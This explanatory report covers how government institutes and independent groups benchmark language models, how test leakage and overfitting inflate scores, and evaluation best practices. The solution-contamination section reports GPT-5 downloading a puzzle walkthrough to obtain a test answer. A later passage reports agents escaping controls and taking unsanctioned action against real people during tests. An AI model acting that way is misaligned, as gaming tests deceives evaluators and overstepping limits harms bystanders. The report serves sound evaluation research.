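# Government and Independent Benchmarks for Language Models: Running the Tests and Preventing Leakage

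## What a benchmark measures and how leakage distorts it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and people use it to compare computer systems. Government institutes, standards agencies and independent research groups run benchmarks on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Officials and companies consult the scores when they decide which models to release, buy or restrict. Those decisions can go wrong when a score overstates what a model can do. One cause is leakage, in which test items or their answers reach the model or its developers and raise the score without improving the model's ability.

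A language model takes in text and produces more text. A very large set of numbers, called parameters, determines what it writes in reply to a given input. Developers set these parameters by training the model. In the main stage, the model goes through an enormous quantity of text, predicting each next word or word fragment. A training procedure compares the predictions with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve later predictions. Further training on sample answers and on ratings of the model's own answers makes it follow instructions.

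During testing, the model's parameters stay fixed. The tester gives the model a task, and a person or program marks the result. Each question or task in a benchmark is called an item, such as a multiple-choice chemistry question or a software bug that the model has to fix. In the simplest scheme, every answer is right or wrong and the score is the percentage of right answers, so a model that solves 650 of 1,000 items scores 65%. Many current benchmarks test models as agents, which means that software around the model lets it run commands, open files and take many steps before it submits an answer.

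### From the test to new tasks

The tester already has the answers to those 1,000 items, so the score is useful for predicting performance on others like them, where the model should succeed at about the same rate. Every benchmark depends on that inference, which holds if the items are a fair sample of the tasks people care about and the model has no advantage on them that it would lack on new items.

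A sample can be too narrow without any leakage. In 1995 a US Navy laboratory held the sixth Message Understanding Conference, an evaluation of programs that extract facts from text. The best program at finding names of people, organisations and places found 96% of them, and 97% of the names it reported were correct. All the test articles came from the *Wall Street Journal*, and Grishman and Sundheim, in *Message Understanding Conference-6*, warned readers to keep that limited range in mind. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, argue that researchers should check their scores, as psychologists do, for reliability (whether a second measurement would agree with the first) and validity (whether the score measures what people take it to measure).

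Leakage violates the other condition, that the items are new to the model. Keeping test items unseen was an organisational problem long before language models existed, and US government agencies worked out a routine for it in the 1980s.

### Blind testing at DARPA and NIST

American funders had largely given up on speech and language research by the early 1980s. Church and Hestness credit Charles Wayne of DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, with restarting the funding in the middle of the decade by putting evaluation first. They think no other sort of programme could have been funded in America at the time. *Language resources, intelligence, and community* (Liberman, 2018) connects the design of the new programmes with an old accusation by John Pierce, who had managed the team that invented the transistor. Pierce held that the field lived on glamour and deceit and produced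 no sure knowledge.

DARPA responded with what Liberman calls the common-task structure. The organisers first published a detailed task definition and evaluation plan, which they had drawn up with the researchers. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote and published the scoring software. All participants worked from the same training data and used the same development test to check their progress. The organisers withheld a separate evaluation test for periodic public comparisons. When the results came out, participants also had to explain their methods to the sponsor and to one another.

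Speech recognition came first. In March 1987 NIST, then the National Bureau of Standards, coordinated a test of systems that transcribed spoken sentences with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Under the rules in *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987), the two contractors, Carnegie Mellon University and the company BBN, received their test recordings only in the last week of February. Visitors then went to both sites and each read 30 sentences into a microphone, so the systems were also tested on voices from outside the recorded collection. The contractors were not allowed to use test material to adapt their systems, or to tune them by analysing and re-using it.

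The bureau tightened its procedure over time. *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* (Pallett, 1988) records that the bureau chose recordings for the June 1988 test that no earlier test had used, and kept its evaluation sets back for later years. Eight of the twelve test speakers also appeared in another part of the collection, so researchers agreed on a standard training set of 72 speakers that excluded those eight. A single scoring program replaced the contractors' own, partly because the contractors wrote words differently. BBN's system, for example, treated San Diego as two words, while the standard list had it as one. Pallett acknowledged that one flaw remained: the bureau had picked each speaker's test sentences in consecutive blocks, although people tend to read carefully at the start of a recording session and more casually towards the end.

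The Message Understanding Conferences, which also began in 1987 and had DARPA's support, applied a similar discipline to written text. Participants received sample messages, at first about naval sightings and engagements, and built systems to extract the facts. Shortly before each conference they received test messages and ran them through their unchanged systems. The organisers compared the output with a hand-prepared answer key, and only groups that took part in the evaluation could attend. In 1995 participants learned at the start of September which kind of event they had to extract. The test data arrived four weeks later, and results were due by the end of that week.

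Harman's *The Text Retrieval Conferences* says that work inspired TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, which tests search systems. Donna Harman of NIST and Charles Wayne started it in 1992, and the first round drew 28 participants. According to NIST's *A Brief History of TREC*, the participants worked with two gigabytes of text and 50 topics. NIST's *About TREC* describes the procedure. NIST supplies documents and questions, and participants run their own systems and send back the documents those systems rank highest. Only then does NIST pool the results and judge which documents are relevant. Nobody can leak a complete answer key for a new question while the systems are running, because it doesn't exist yet.

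### Why unseen data stopped staying unseen

These programmes could keep a test unseen because someone knew what data the systems were trained on. In 1988 an organiser could compare a list of 12 test speakers with a list of 72 training speakers. Developers of language models gather much of their text from the public web, too much for anyone to read, and seldom publish a full inventory. A benchmark posted online can end up in the training data, and so can a paper that prints sample items, a forum thread about a disputed answer or a student's copy with the solutions filled in. Developers can search for exact copies and delete them, but paraphrases, translations and fragments are much harder to find.

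Keeping a benchmark's files private only partly prevents leakage, because many benchmarks reuse material that was already public. In SWE-bench Verified, models fix bugs in open-source software that programmers have already fixed in public. Cybench consists of computer-security puzzles from past hacking competitions, and competitors or organisers have posted full solutions to many of them. A model whose training ended before new items were written cannot have trained on them, but later models can once the items or discussions of them are online.

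Incentives have changed too. DARPA's contractors followed their sponsor's rules and used shared data. A company that trains a language model chooses its own data and has commercial reasons to want a high score, so an outside tester has to find out what test material the model was trained on, often without the company's records.

### Training contamination

Training contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test items or their answers. A model that has memorized an answer can reproduce it without being able to work it out, and its score then reflects memorization as well as ability.

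The 1987 speech test had an early form of leakage. BBN had written the 2,200 sentences from which the test sentences came, and both contractors had the whole set. Pallett acknowledged that in some cases they had fitted their grammars, the rules that limit which word sequences a system will consider, to that set, including the test sentences. Those systems had not been exposed to the test recordings beforehand, but their grammars reflected what the speakers might say. The test rules also required results without a grammar, which gave the bureau a second set of figures free of this advantage.

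An invented example shows how memorised items can reverse a ranking. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and model A can solve 60% of new items of the same kind. The benchmark was in A's training data, and A has memorised the answers to 200 items, or 20% of the test. It gets those 200 right. On the other 800 it does as well as it would on new items and solves 60% of them, which is 480. Its score is

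0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68, or 68%.

Model B has had no exposure to the benchmark. It can solve 65% of new items and scores 65%. The ranking puts A above B, so a buyer who follows it gets the weaker model. On 1,000 new items, A would solve about 600 and B about 650.

More generally, if *p* is the share of new items that a model can solve and *m* is the share of the test that it has memorised, then

score = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *p*,

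and the score exceeds the true ability by *m* × (1 − *p*). Memorisation therefore helps weak models most. With 20% of the test memorised, a model that can solve 30% of new items gains 14 points, while one that can solve 90% gains only 2. Model A did not need as much as 20%, either: it draws level with B once it has memorised 125 of the 1,000 items.

The formula assumes that the memorised items are a random sample of the test, with the usual mix of easy and hard ones. If model A had memorised only items it could solve anyway, its score would stay at 60%. If it had memorised 200 items it would otherwise have failed, it would score 80%. Nobody can tell from the score alone how much a model has memorised. A score of 68% could come from a model that has memorised nothing and solves 68% of new items, from model A, or from a model that has memorised half the test and solves only 36% of new items.

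### Overfitting to the test

A score can also be unreliable even if no test item was ever in the training data. Developers score many versions of a model on the same test and keep the best one, whose lead is partly real and partly luck with those particular items. If they repeat this until the scores no longer predict performance on new items, they have overfit to the test.

Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model on a 100-item benchmark and reports the highest score. If every version can solve exactly 60% of new items, chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of about 4.9 points. The highest of 20 such scores is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the developer would report about 69%. On a 1,000-item test, the standard deviation is about 1.5 points and the highest score averages about 63%. These figures assume that chance affects each version's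 score independently. Real versions of one model tend to succeed and fail on the same items, which makes the effect smaller.

Pallett's 1987 rules banned tuning through repeated use of the test, but they let contractors reuse the test sentences to compare grammars, algorithms and system designs. He conceded that such extensive use "constitutes training on test material" and that it limited what the sentences would be good for afterwards.

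The common-task method made repeated testing easy because the scoring was automatic and the code was public. Liberman recalls that researchers who had resented two tests a year began to test themselves every hour. Under DARPA's arrangement, they could do this on development data while the evaluation test was withheld. Unless somebody creates a similar division for a public language-model benchmark, developers practise on the same items that decide the published ranking. Competition for rank increases the pressure to test repeatedly. Church and Hestness worried in 2019 that the research literature was becoming a giant leaderboard, where publication depended on little besides numbers.

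### Solution contamination

A model can also find the answer during the test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the evaluation centre inside NIST, calls this solution contamination, which occurs when an agent solves a task using information that the tester did not intend it to have and that it would lack in the real situation the test imitates. For example, a programmer fixing a new bug cannot look up how someone else later fixed it. If an agent can do so during a test, its score will predict little about how well it fixes new bugs.

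CAISI found an example in its own records of Cybench, a benchmark in which the model has to break into a software system or examine digital evidence to find a secret string. OpenAI's GPT-5 used its command-line tools to download a published walkthrough of the puzzle, searched it for the characters that begin the secret string, and submitted the match. The scoring program counted the puzzle as solved. CAISI found that successful shortcuts like this were relatively rare on most of its benchmarks, but attempts were far more common.

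Training contamination and solution contamination call for different precautions. Items that postdate a model's release cannot have been in its training data, but an agent with internet access may still find their answers. Blocking internet access does not prevent all solution contamination. CAISI discovered that agents had found one Cybench answer that somebody had accidentally left in a configuration file in the test environment.

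## Who runs the tests: government institutes and independent programmes

DARPA could impose its rules in 1987 because it was paying for the systems it tested. Governments lack that power over today's language model companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because these companies raise their own money. In most countries, an official who wants to examine a model before its release has to ask for it. How far anyone can rely on a tester therefore depends on whether the law gives it a right to the model, how it gets access, who pays, who sees the results first and who may publish them.

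### The US centre and its agreements

Under President Biden, the Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute inside NIST. The institute had no power to demand access to models, so it negotiated with developers, and in August 2024 it announced research and testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented the change as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". CAISI then renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*.

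Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre can evaluate models before and after release, and by that month it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards. A public version refuses many requests for help with hacking, so testing it would measure those refusals as well as the model's skill. Staff from other agencies may take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts, and some testing can happen in classified settings.

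All of this is voluntary. The centre needs no agreement to test open-weight models, since anyone can download them, but it still needs computers to run them on. In February 2026, as Hansen reported in *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews*, NIST looked for vendors that could set up newly released open-weight models quickly. It also signalled that vendors should not keep the data that passed through, which would include the centre's test prompts.

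In autumn 2026 CAISI changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to ExecutiveGov, the change followed an executive order telling agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says that the centre leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. The centre is also the industry's main point of contact in government, and it represents American interests abroad against what NIST regards as burdensome foreign regulation. The office that tests American companies' models therefore also promotes those companies' interests.

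### The UK institute and Inspect

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has tested frontier models (the most capable available) since November 2023, and it too relies on developers' consent. UK AISI says it has a research partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared data and joint publications, and that it works with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere under broader memoranda between those companies and the British government. Microsoft describes its partnerships with both the American and British testers in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*.

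The two institutes differ more in funding than in law. The Associated Press reports in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that the US centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, which would make the British budget roughly $80 million.

UK AISI also open-sourced its evaluation framework, Inspect, in 2024. A tester specifies the test items, the instructions and tools the model will have, and the rule for marking its answers. Inspect then runs the test and saves a full transcript of what the model wrote and did. A second tester can run the same task on another model, or read the transcripts to see how the model reached an answer and notice, for example, if an agent downloaded a walkthrough. METR, an American non-profit discussed below, has moved its tests to Inspect.

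Sharing software is easier than sharing results. When UK AISI published its first technical findings in May 2024, it identified the models only by colour, so readers could see that some did better than others without knowing which models they were. The institute published a public analysis of trends, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, only after two years of testing.

### Testing under the law in Europe and China

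The European Union has gone further than either country by writing access into law. Its AI Act lets the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, evaluate a general-purpose model when the documents it has requested are not enough to establish whether the developer is complying, or when it wants to investigate a serious EU-wide risk. The Commission can demand access through the developer's interface or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to run the evaluation. It can fine a company that refuses. The 2024 text set August 2026 as the start of these powers. Results go to the Commission first, and confidentiality rules protect the developer's trade secrets.

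China also requires testing by law, but leaves much of the work to the companies. Since August 2023, providers of public chatbots that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Under a technical standard that a national committee issued in 2024, each provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, including political content. The provider, or an outside body it hires, then tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Because providers write the questions themselves, they know them in advance, and the test has none of the protection that NIST gave its speech recordings. The regulator publishes the names of registered services but not their scores. State research bodies, such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology under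 the industry ministry, also run their own benchmarks.

### Singapore, Japan and the international network

Singapore and Japan set up institutes in 2024, but neither can compel developers to cooperate. Singapore's grew out of a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, and Japan's is part of a government agency for information technology. Japan's institute has concentrated on guides to evaluation and red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model to find its weaknesses. Singapore's has put much of its effort into joint tests with other countries, including one in which several institutes examined two models in ten languages. A safety score in English may not hold in Malay or Telugu, and one national institute would struggle to find enough competent speakers to check.

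Those joint tests came out of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and first convened in San Francisco that November. It has since become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that UK AISI says reflects a shared commitment to rigorous, evidence-driven work. The new name drops "Safety", as the names of the American and British institutes did in 2025. The network has no model access or inspection powers of its own. Its members compare methods and publish lists of good practice, most recently after meeting in Seoul in July 2026, according to UK AISI.

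### Independent programmes and their ties

Researchers outside government have no legal right to access a model either. They can buy access to a released model like any other customer, but they need the developer's invitation to test an unreleased one.

METR, a non-profit group in Berkeley, California, measures how long a task AI agents can complete without help. It is funded by donations, and in 2025 it said that it had taken no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although some had given it free model access and computing credits. Providing access still gives a company influence. METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to review and approve the text. The Associated Press points out that developers that praise outside evaluators can also limit what those evaluators see or stop working with them.

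The other well-known programmes have various ties to the AI industry. Epoch AI, a non-profit research group that runs many benchmarks on released models, relies mainly on grants, but OpenAI funded its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded ARC Prize, a non-profit that sets abstract puzzles for AI systems. In 2025 they also founded Ndea, a company that develops AI, so they could one day have a commercial stake in how a model scores. MLCommons is a consortium whose member companies, including chip makers and model developers, pay for its work and help design its tests. Its AILuminate benchmark, released in December 2024, grades how reliably a chatbot avoids harmful answers.

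Stanford University's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) began in 2022 by comparing 30 models under the same conditions. Three were closed to the public, so the researchers depended on the developers for access. Percy Liang, who led the project, also co-founded Together AI, which sells access to open-weight models.

Scale AI has the most direct commercial interest. It sells training data to model developers while ranking their models on its own leaderboards, and in June 2025 Meta, itself a model developer, bought 49% of the company. Scale also works with the US government. FedScoop, in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 models on it, and the best answered roughly 67% correctly. The models usually answered even when they recognised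 that a question might be dangerous. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models overfit to widely circulated ones. That is a sound reason for a government to want private questions, though Scale also profits from selling evaluations.

| Tester | Legal basis | Access to models | Who pays | Who sees results first, and who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
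| CAISSI (US) | Unit of NIST; cannot compel developers | Voluntary agreements; open-weight models | US government, $10 million a year | Government, with feedback to developers; White House officials have reportedly restricted publication |
| UK AISI | Part of a ministry; cannot compel developers | Voluntary agreements; open-weight models | UK government, roughly $80 million a year | Government and developers; the institute chooses what to publish |
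| EU AI Office | AI Act | Commission can demand access | EU budget | The Commission, under confidentiality rules |
| Singapore and Japan | Government institutes; cannot compel developers | Open-weight models and voluntary cooperation | Their governments | The institutes |
| Chinese regulators | Rules on public generative services | Condition of offering the service | Providers pay for their own assessments | Regulators; they publish registered names but no scores |
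| METR | None (non-profit) | Public access; invitation for unreleased models | Donations | METR, sometimes after company review |
| Epoch AI, ARC Prize, HELM | None (non-profits and a university) | Mostly public access | Grants and donations; Epoch also takes commissions | The testers |
| MLCommons | None (industry consortium) | Public access and cooperation with companies | Member companies | The consortium |
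| Scale AI | None (company); research agreement with the US centre | Mostly public access | Its own revenue and investors | Scale |

### The US centre after June 2026

The American centre's position has changed most in the last column. In June 2026 the Hindustan Times, in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, carried a *Wall Street Journal* report based on unnamed sources. It said that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the administration carried out a new executive order. It also said the White House had told CAISI to take down the May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's list of AI news still lacked the announcement in mid-November, though a press-release service has kept the text. CAISI continued to evaluate models within the government.

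The halt had exceptions. CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. On 23 July, CAISI and UK AISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), on a model from Moonshot AI, another Chinese company. The testers had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers warned that the network had no active defenders.

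NIST's November list has no later assessment of a particular model, but it also omits GLM-5.2, so other assessments could be missing. CAISI had published few assessments even before the halt. NIST's list of the centre's work up to June 2026 has two from its time as CAISI, both of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The joint pre-release tests with Britain date from when it was the AI Safety Institute. By June 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, but it had shared most of its findings, particularly on American models, only with government and the developers.

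By November the centre was also short of leadership. The Associated Press (AP) reported that it had hired a director in April and lost him within days, and that his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST was doubling as acting director. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the AP that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The news website The Information had already reported a plan to move three senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They were to report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre some six months earlier.

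The centre kept issuing guidance, which qualifies the agency's report that it had stopped publishing its research. In October CAISSI, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents escape their controls during training or testing. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. According to ExecutiveGov, one of them is to confirm containment before agents resume work. Government testers face the same problem. UK AISI disclosed that agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

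On 24 November NIST opened its draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for public comment until 22 February. "Uplift" means how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. Such guidance can improve other people's tests, but buyers cannot use it to look up how a given model did.

### Political influence or political standing

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objected to treating model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy, which he thinks crowds out consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Others argued that working closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps more funding.

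Events in June give that second argument some support. A national security memorandum named security officials in its section on AI threats and left CAISI out. Some officials also thought the executive order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing, according to the Hindustan Times. People with authority may not read a small Commerce Department unit's measurements, even if they are excellent. A White House official told The Information that the move was made because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The move has not yet brought more money, and in November the centre's allocation was still $10 million.

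Nobody has publicly shown that an official changed a score. The reported interference concerns publication, which could mislead readers even if every published score is correct. If the centre tested five American and five Chinese models and officials released only the Chinese results, readers would learn nothing about the American models' weaknesses. The assessments published since June fit that pattern, but they also concern open-weight models, which anyone can download without an agreement with a developer, so the centre may have been freer to discuss them.

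Some secrecy is legitimate, because a detailed account of how a model attacks a network might help an attacker. The Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts this but argues that it justifies only narrow restrictions. Axios reported in August that the administration will not publish its updated framework for voluntary testing, including the evaluation criteria and the list of companies it covers. Publishing the criteria and the names would reveal little to an attacker and would let outsiders judge whether the government tested every company in the same way.

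### A clearinghouse for auditors

In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* that companies no longer choose their own testers. Congress would create a federal clearinghouse to accredit private audit firms against minimum standards and assign one to each audit. Companies that opted in would pay a fee to support the auditors. A developer could then no longer pick a lenient auditor or threaten to take its business elsewhere.

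In their proposal, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh compare the present situation with car makers rating their own crash safety. They say that AI safety claims rely "entirely" on tests run by the companies or by vendors the companies choose. That goes too far, given the work of CAISI and UK AISI, but it is closer to the truth for what the public can read. They prefer private auditors to a stronger federal agency because they think two Supreme Court cases weaken neutral technical oversight from inside the government. *Loper Bright* ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies.

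The plan's main difficulty is that the clearinghouse would itself be a federal body, and a White House that can influence CAISI might also influence which firms the clearinghouse accredits. The damage would probably be smaller, because several private firms would hold the findings and an official would have to pressure each of them. This protection would depend on the firms having the right to publish without the developer's approval.

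A second weakness is that the fee is opt-in, so a company that expected a bad result could stay out. The plan would work only if customers, insurers or legislators treated a company's absence as a warning. Competent auditors are also scarce. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, says that the private sector has nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that almost 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into it. Fees might pay for computers, but they would not quickly produce experts without ties to the laboratories. White House advisers, including the investor David Sacks, have warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models, whoever runs it.

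Congress considered a similar assignment system for credit rating agencies. Banks choose and pay the agencies that rate their securities, and after the 2008 crisis the Senate voted for a board that would assign the agencies instead. Opponents argued that a firm with guaranteed work has less reason to do it well. The final law replaced the board with a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never set up an assignment system. AI auditors would face the same incentive problem unless the clearinghouse checked their work, for example by having a second auditor repeat some of the tests.

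## Choosing what to measure, which benchmarks to use and the test conditions

Two auditors testing the same model for the same ability could get different scores even if neither made a mistake. They might word the instructions differently, allow the model different amounts of computation, or choose different benchmarks. Two documents from 2026 aim to make these choices more consistent.

CAISI wrote the first, NIST AI 800-2, mainly for technical staff who test AI systems. NIST released it as an initial public draft on 30 January with the announcement *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Its practices are voluntary and cover automated benchmarks, in which software marks the answers. The second is *Best Practice*, which the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July for outside testers who use existing benchmarks.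 The members still cited the initial draft of AI 800-2 then, so NIST had probably not issued a final version.

The two documents agree on most points, partly because they share an origin. CAISI hosted the network's members in San Diego in December 2025, and the consensus reached there reflects many of CAISI's own efforts, according to NIST (2026). The documents' agreement is therefore weaker evidence for their advice than if two groups had reached it independently.

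### From a purpose to an ability

Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that CAISI wants evaluators to document what they are trying to measure and how they will use the results before they look at any benchmark.

Suppose a government department wants a model that can fix bugs in its payroll software. Its next step is to define the ability, or construct, that it will measure. "Good at programming" would be too vague. A usable definition would be the ability to find and fix a reported bug in a large existing program, without human help, so that the program passes its tests. This definition leaves out writing new programs and explaining changes to colleagues. The department should record those omissions, because its results will be weak evidence of either skill.

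The network also advises evaluators to measure the parts of an ability separately where they can. One model might fail because it cannot find the faulty file, while another finds the file but writes a bad fix. Staff could help the first model, but not the second, by pointing to the file.

### Construct validity

A benchmark has construct validity if it measures the ability the evaluator has defined. A benchmark can be valid for one purpose but not for another.

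DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI built with the American centre, is suitable for the narrow purpose of measuring how accurately models answer realistic chemistry questions that could serve good or harmful ends. FedScoop, relaying Scale's own account, reports that experts curated the questions, PhD-level evaluators reviewed them, and Scale withheld the data from developers. Scale also says that models were generally right about half the time, which leaves plenty of room to tell them apart.

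Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, also wanted to study how much uplift a model can give a novice. Accuracy alone does not measure this, because a model might give a correct procedure that the novice could not carry out or would have found in a textbook anyway. Measuring uplift requires comparing people who have the model with people who do not.

A clearer failure arises when a housing agency wants to know whether a chatbot steers home buyers towards different neighbourhoods according to race. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), an American civil-rights group, tested several models for this kind of steering. NFHA and 17 other organisations argue in *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that current benchmarks were not designed to detect such discrimination.

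The agency could test for racial bias by giving the model pairs of buyers who differ only in race and comparing the homes it recommends. This would suit the agency's purpose better than BBQ, a widely used benchmark of social bias, though BBQ may work well for its intended purpose. BBQ consists of multiple-choice questions about short scenes. In many of them the text does not contain enough information, so the right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that relies on a stereotype picks one of the people instead. A model could answer every such question correctly and still recommend different streets to a Black buyer and a white buyer with the same income.

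Evaluators can also check a benchmark against others. Two benchmarks of the same ability should rank models in roughly the same order (psychologists call this convergent validity), and benchmarks of different abilities should agree less (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks to 56 AI benchmarks. A high correlation by itself is weak evidence that two benchmarks measure the same ability, because newer and larger models tend to do better at almost everything.

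### Surveying and screening benchmarks

The network recommends surveying public benchmarks, many of which come ready to run in Inspect, UK AISI's testing software. For each one, the evaluator should write down what its builders claim it measures and check the claim by reading some of the items. The department with the payroll software would probably find SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. Fixing these bugs is close to the ability the department defined. If its payroll program is in COBOL, an older programming language still common in government, the benchmark is only indirect evidence, and the department would need some reason to think that skill in Python carries over.

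The evaluator then considers difficulty. A benchmark cannot rank models that all score near zero, and it is saturated when the strongest models score too high for it to separate them. For example, if two models score 96% and 97% on 200 items, they differ by only two items, which could easily be due to chance. A few wrong answer keys would make the comparison even less reliable, since a model could lose marks for correct answers.

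A human score on the same items helps evaluators interpret a model's score. A model's score of 10% may look poor until the evaluator learns that specialists also score 10%. The network says that such human baselines should be statistically robust, which takes more than a handful of volunteers.

Items that all come from one source may share quirks, as the *Wall Street Journal* articles in the 1995 conference did, and a wider mix of sources reduces that risk. Detecting small differences between models takes many items. If one model can solve 60% of new items and another 65%, an evaluator that treats the two results as independent needs roughly 1,500 items for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 95% confidence level. Comparing the models item by item usually requires fewer. Many benchmarks have only a few hundred items, so an evaluator may have to combine several benchmarks or accept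 that it can detect only large differences.

Advice on contamination risk is fairly thin. The network notes that keeping questions or answers private reduces the risk. According to DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), CAISI recommends canary strings, unique markers that let a tester check whether a model was trained on the test files. An evaluator choosing among public benchmarks can do little more at this stage than prefer newer items and record the risk.

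The available benchmarks are also skewed towards abilities that a program can mark. Smith reports that CAISI considers automated benchmarks most useful when tasks are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and less useful for subjective tasks or those with a person in the loop. The department can automatically check whether a bug fix passes its tests, but not so easily whether the next programmer will understand it. If it ranks models only on passing tests, it may buy one that writes correct but unreadable code. The network's remedy is to justify the use of automatic marking in each case and to compare the automatic marks with human judgements on a sample.

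### Fixing the list before seeing the results

An evaluator should choose its benchmarks before running them, because otherwise the results can influence the choice. Suppose two models are equally able, and the gap between their scores on each of ten benchmarks is due only to chance, with a standard deviation of three points. If an evaluator runs all ten and reports the three on which model A did best, A will wrongly appear to lead by about 3.2 points on average, even though every reported score is accurate.

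Evaluators can bias the choice of benchmarks without intending to mislead. An evaluator who expects model A to win may look hard for faults in the benchmarks where it loses and drop those benchmarks, but never check the ones where it wins, which may have just as many faults.

Researchers in medicine and psychology reduce this problem through preregistration, committing to a plan before they collect data. The network considers this best practice for AI evaluation too, with evaluators documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they start setting up the model. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a protocol for this. CAISI has committed to its own suite of benchmarks in advance.

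An evaluator that already knows roughly how the models perform can still preregister a favourable list of benchmarks. Preregistration also makes it awkward to drop a benchmark that turns out to be broken. An evaluator that drops one should report the change and the reason, and ideally give the results with and without that benchmark.

### The conditions of the run

A model's score depends on the exact version of the model, the instructions it receives, the software around it and the amount of computing it may use. An evaluator has to choose each of these, even if only by accepting a default.

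The computing budget is one of the easiest test conditions to overlook. Developers and testers count it in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. DCOD gives the example of a limit of 500,000 weighted tokens for an agent's input and output, which it says stops a model from beating its rivals through unlimited computing. But some models cost several times as much per token as others, so a limit in dollars might produce a different ranking.

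In 2026, UK AISI measured how the token budget affected agents' performance on two simulated computer networks, one belonging to a company and one to an industrial plant. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. A test capped at 10 million tokens would have underestimated what an attacker with a larger budget could do with the same model.

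When several test conditions change at once, it is hard to tell what caused a difference in scores. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. Epoch tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. OpenAI had used a large amount of computing power, the released model was a different version, and the two sets of problems were not identical. The published figures don't show how much each of these contributed to the gap.

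The choice of model version alone can change a result a great deal. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, on LMArena, a website where visitors compare two answers and vote for the better one. That version ranked second, while the version that the public could download ranked 32nd.

Even the same version can behave differently depending on which company hosts it. A company that hosts an open-weight model may store its parameters with less precision to save money, or limit how much text the model can take in. The network advises evaluators to record the provider, and to first run a few items and compare the results with the developer's published scores. A large discrepancy may mean that the model is running badly or that the developer's score was too high, so an evaluator should not simply adjust the settings until the numbers match.

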